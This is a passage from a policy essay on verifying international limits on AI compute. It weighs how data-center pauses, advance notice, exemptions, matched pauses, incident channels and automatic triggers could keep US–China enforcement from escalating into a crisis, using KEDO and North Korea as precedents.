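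A pause may not work well alongside a threat of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage as escalating from cyberattacks to measures that can include destroying data centers or chip supply chains. If an agreement makes a pause a step in that escalation, as MIRI's draft does by also authorizing protective actions, the inspected state has good reason to see the pause as preparation for a strike. Stable deterrence also requires each side to see what the other is building. Inspectors would provide some of that information, but a state that fears sabotage may think they are identifying targets.

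Hendrycks and his coauthors recognize some of these dangers. Their proposals for keeping deterrence stable include clearly communicated escalation ladders, greater transparency about data centers, and building AI infrastructure far from cities. The first two would be just as useful to an agreement that relied on pauses.

### Notice and the way out

Advance notice makes a measure look less like an attack, since an attacker would usually want surprise, but it also gives a guilty state time to hide its work. That risk is small for a shipment halt, because the chips have not arrived. For a data center, the verifier should announce well in advance what kinds of evidence lead to a pause, but give only short notice of the pause itself. The 24 hours allowed on the earlier ladder would give diplomats time to explain the order to the inspected state's military, and the site could complete less than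 2% of a 58-day run in that time. The verifier would have to block large file transfers during those hours.

States could also list in advance any chips that their air defenses or emergency services depend on, and accept resident inspectors where those chips are housed instead of shutting them down. That would remove a legitimate military reason to resist a pause. The list would have to be short, because a state that wanted to cheat would want to do its forbidden run on the exempt chips.

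The Iraq embargo showed the danger of making relief depend on a condition that an innocent state cannot meet, and KEDO's condition had the same flaw. North Korea had to dismantle a program it did not publicly acknowledge, and Pollack points out that it had no operating enrichment plant to declare. An AI operator would face the same difficulty if it had to surrender a forbidden model to get its power restored and no such model existed. Restoring power should instead depend on access to the suspicious data hall, the original logs and staff for interviews.

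### Equal exposure and incident channels

The dispute of 2025 suggests that restraint is easier when both sides have something to lose. An agreement could create that condition by requiring the accuser to pause some of its own chips too. If China had to switch off 20,000 of its estimated 1.12 million chips, the United States could switch off the same share of its own stock, which is six times as large. That would be about 120,000 chips, and at $2 per chip-hour, a 30-day pause would cost their American owners about $173 million. China would have less reason to suspect a pretext, because the pause would not change the two countries' relative positions much.

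Having to match the pause might also deter Washington from reporting a real violation, and a state that wanted to slow its rival could provoke an accusation by setting off alarms at its own sites. It would be safer to require the accuser to match the pause only if it requests a second month, by which time investigators should have ruled out the simplest provocations.

An incident channel would let the accuser ask questions before acting and explain what a measure is meant to do. In 2002, the IAEA did not ask for clarification until two weeks after KEDO had announced the suspension. The American and Chinese governments could use the channel they announced in September 2026 to ask such questions, but only if they agree that a suspected violation counts as an incident. The people using it would also need enough technical knowledge to discuss a meter reading.

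Reassurance does little if the other side distrusts it. American officials said several times that they had no intention of invading North Korea, and repeated this in a joint statement with Japan and South Korea on 7 January 2003. Three days later, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had asked for a legal guarantee, and the inspectors had left before the joint statement was issued. Reassurance would probably work better if it came when concerns were first raised, before either side retaliated.

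### Automatic triggers in a crisis

If an agreed rule triggers a measure automatically, the inspected state has less reason to see the measure as a hostile decision. Its leaders accepted the rule, know what comes next and can see the same rule applied to their rival. Automatic steps also spare the accuser's leaders the need to look tough, since they don't have to choose a response in public.

An automatic rule applies regardless of timing. A meter fault during a military standoff over Taiwan would trigger the same shutdown as one in a quiet month, when governments are far less likely to misread each other's intentions. Rules can also trigger each other. Suppose China had a law halting rare-earth exports whenever a foreign verifier stopped Chinese chips, and the United States had a law halting chip shipments whenever China stopped exporting rare earths. A single faulty meter could stop both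 trades before either president heard about it.

The more often a measure is triggered, the greater the risk that it causes a crisis. In the earlier example of 800 site checks a year, pausing automatically on every power mismatch would produce about 39 wrongful pauses. If each had an independent 1% chance of causing a crisis, the chance of at least one crisis a year would be about 32%. An investigation that cleared 95% of the innocent sites first would leave about two wrongful pauses and reduce the chance of a crisis to about 2%. This is another reason to make only the first letter automatic, as on the earlier ladder.

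Measures that end automatically are less dangerous than measures that start automatically. Under the trade truce, the restrictions come back unless both governments act, so a delayed meeting or a quarrel about something else could restart the dispute in January. The deadline does put pressure on them to keep talking, and so far they have met it. A pause with a fixed expiry date ends by default, so the power would return when the 30 days ran out even if the governments were too angry to speak to each other.
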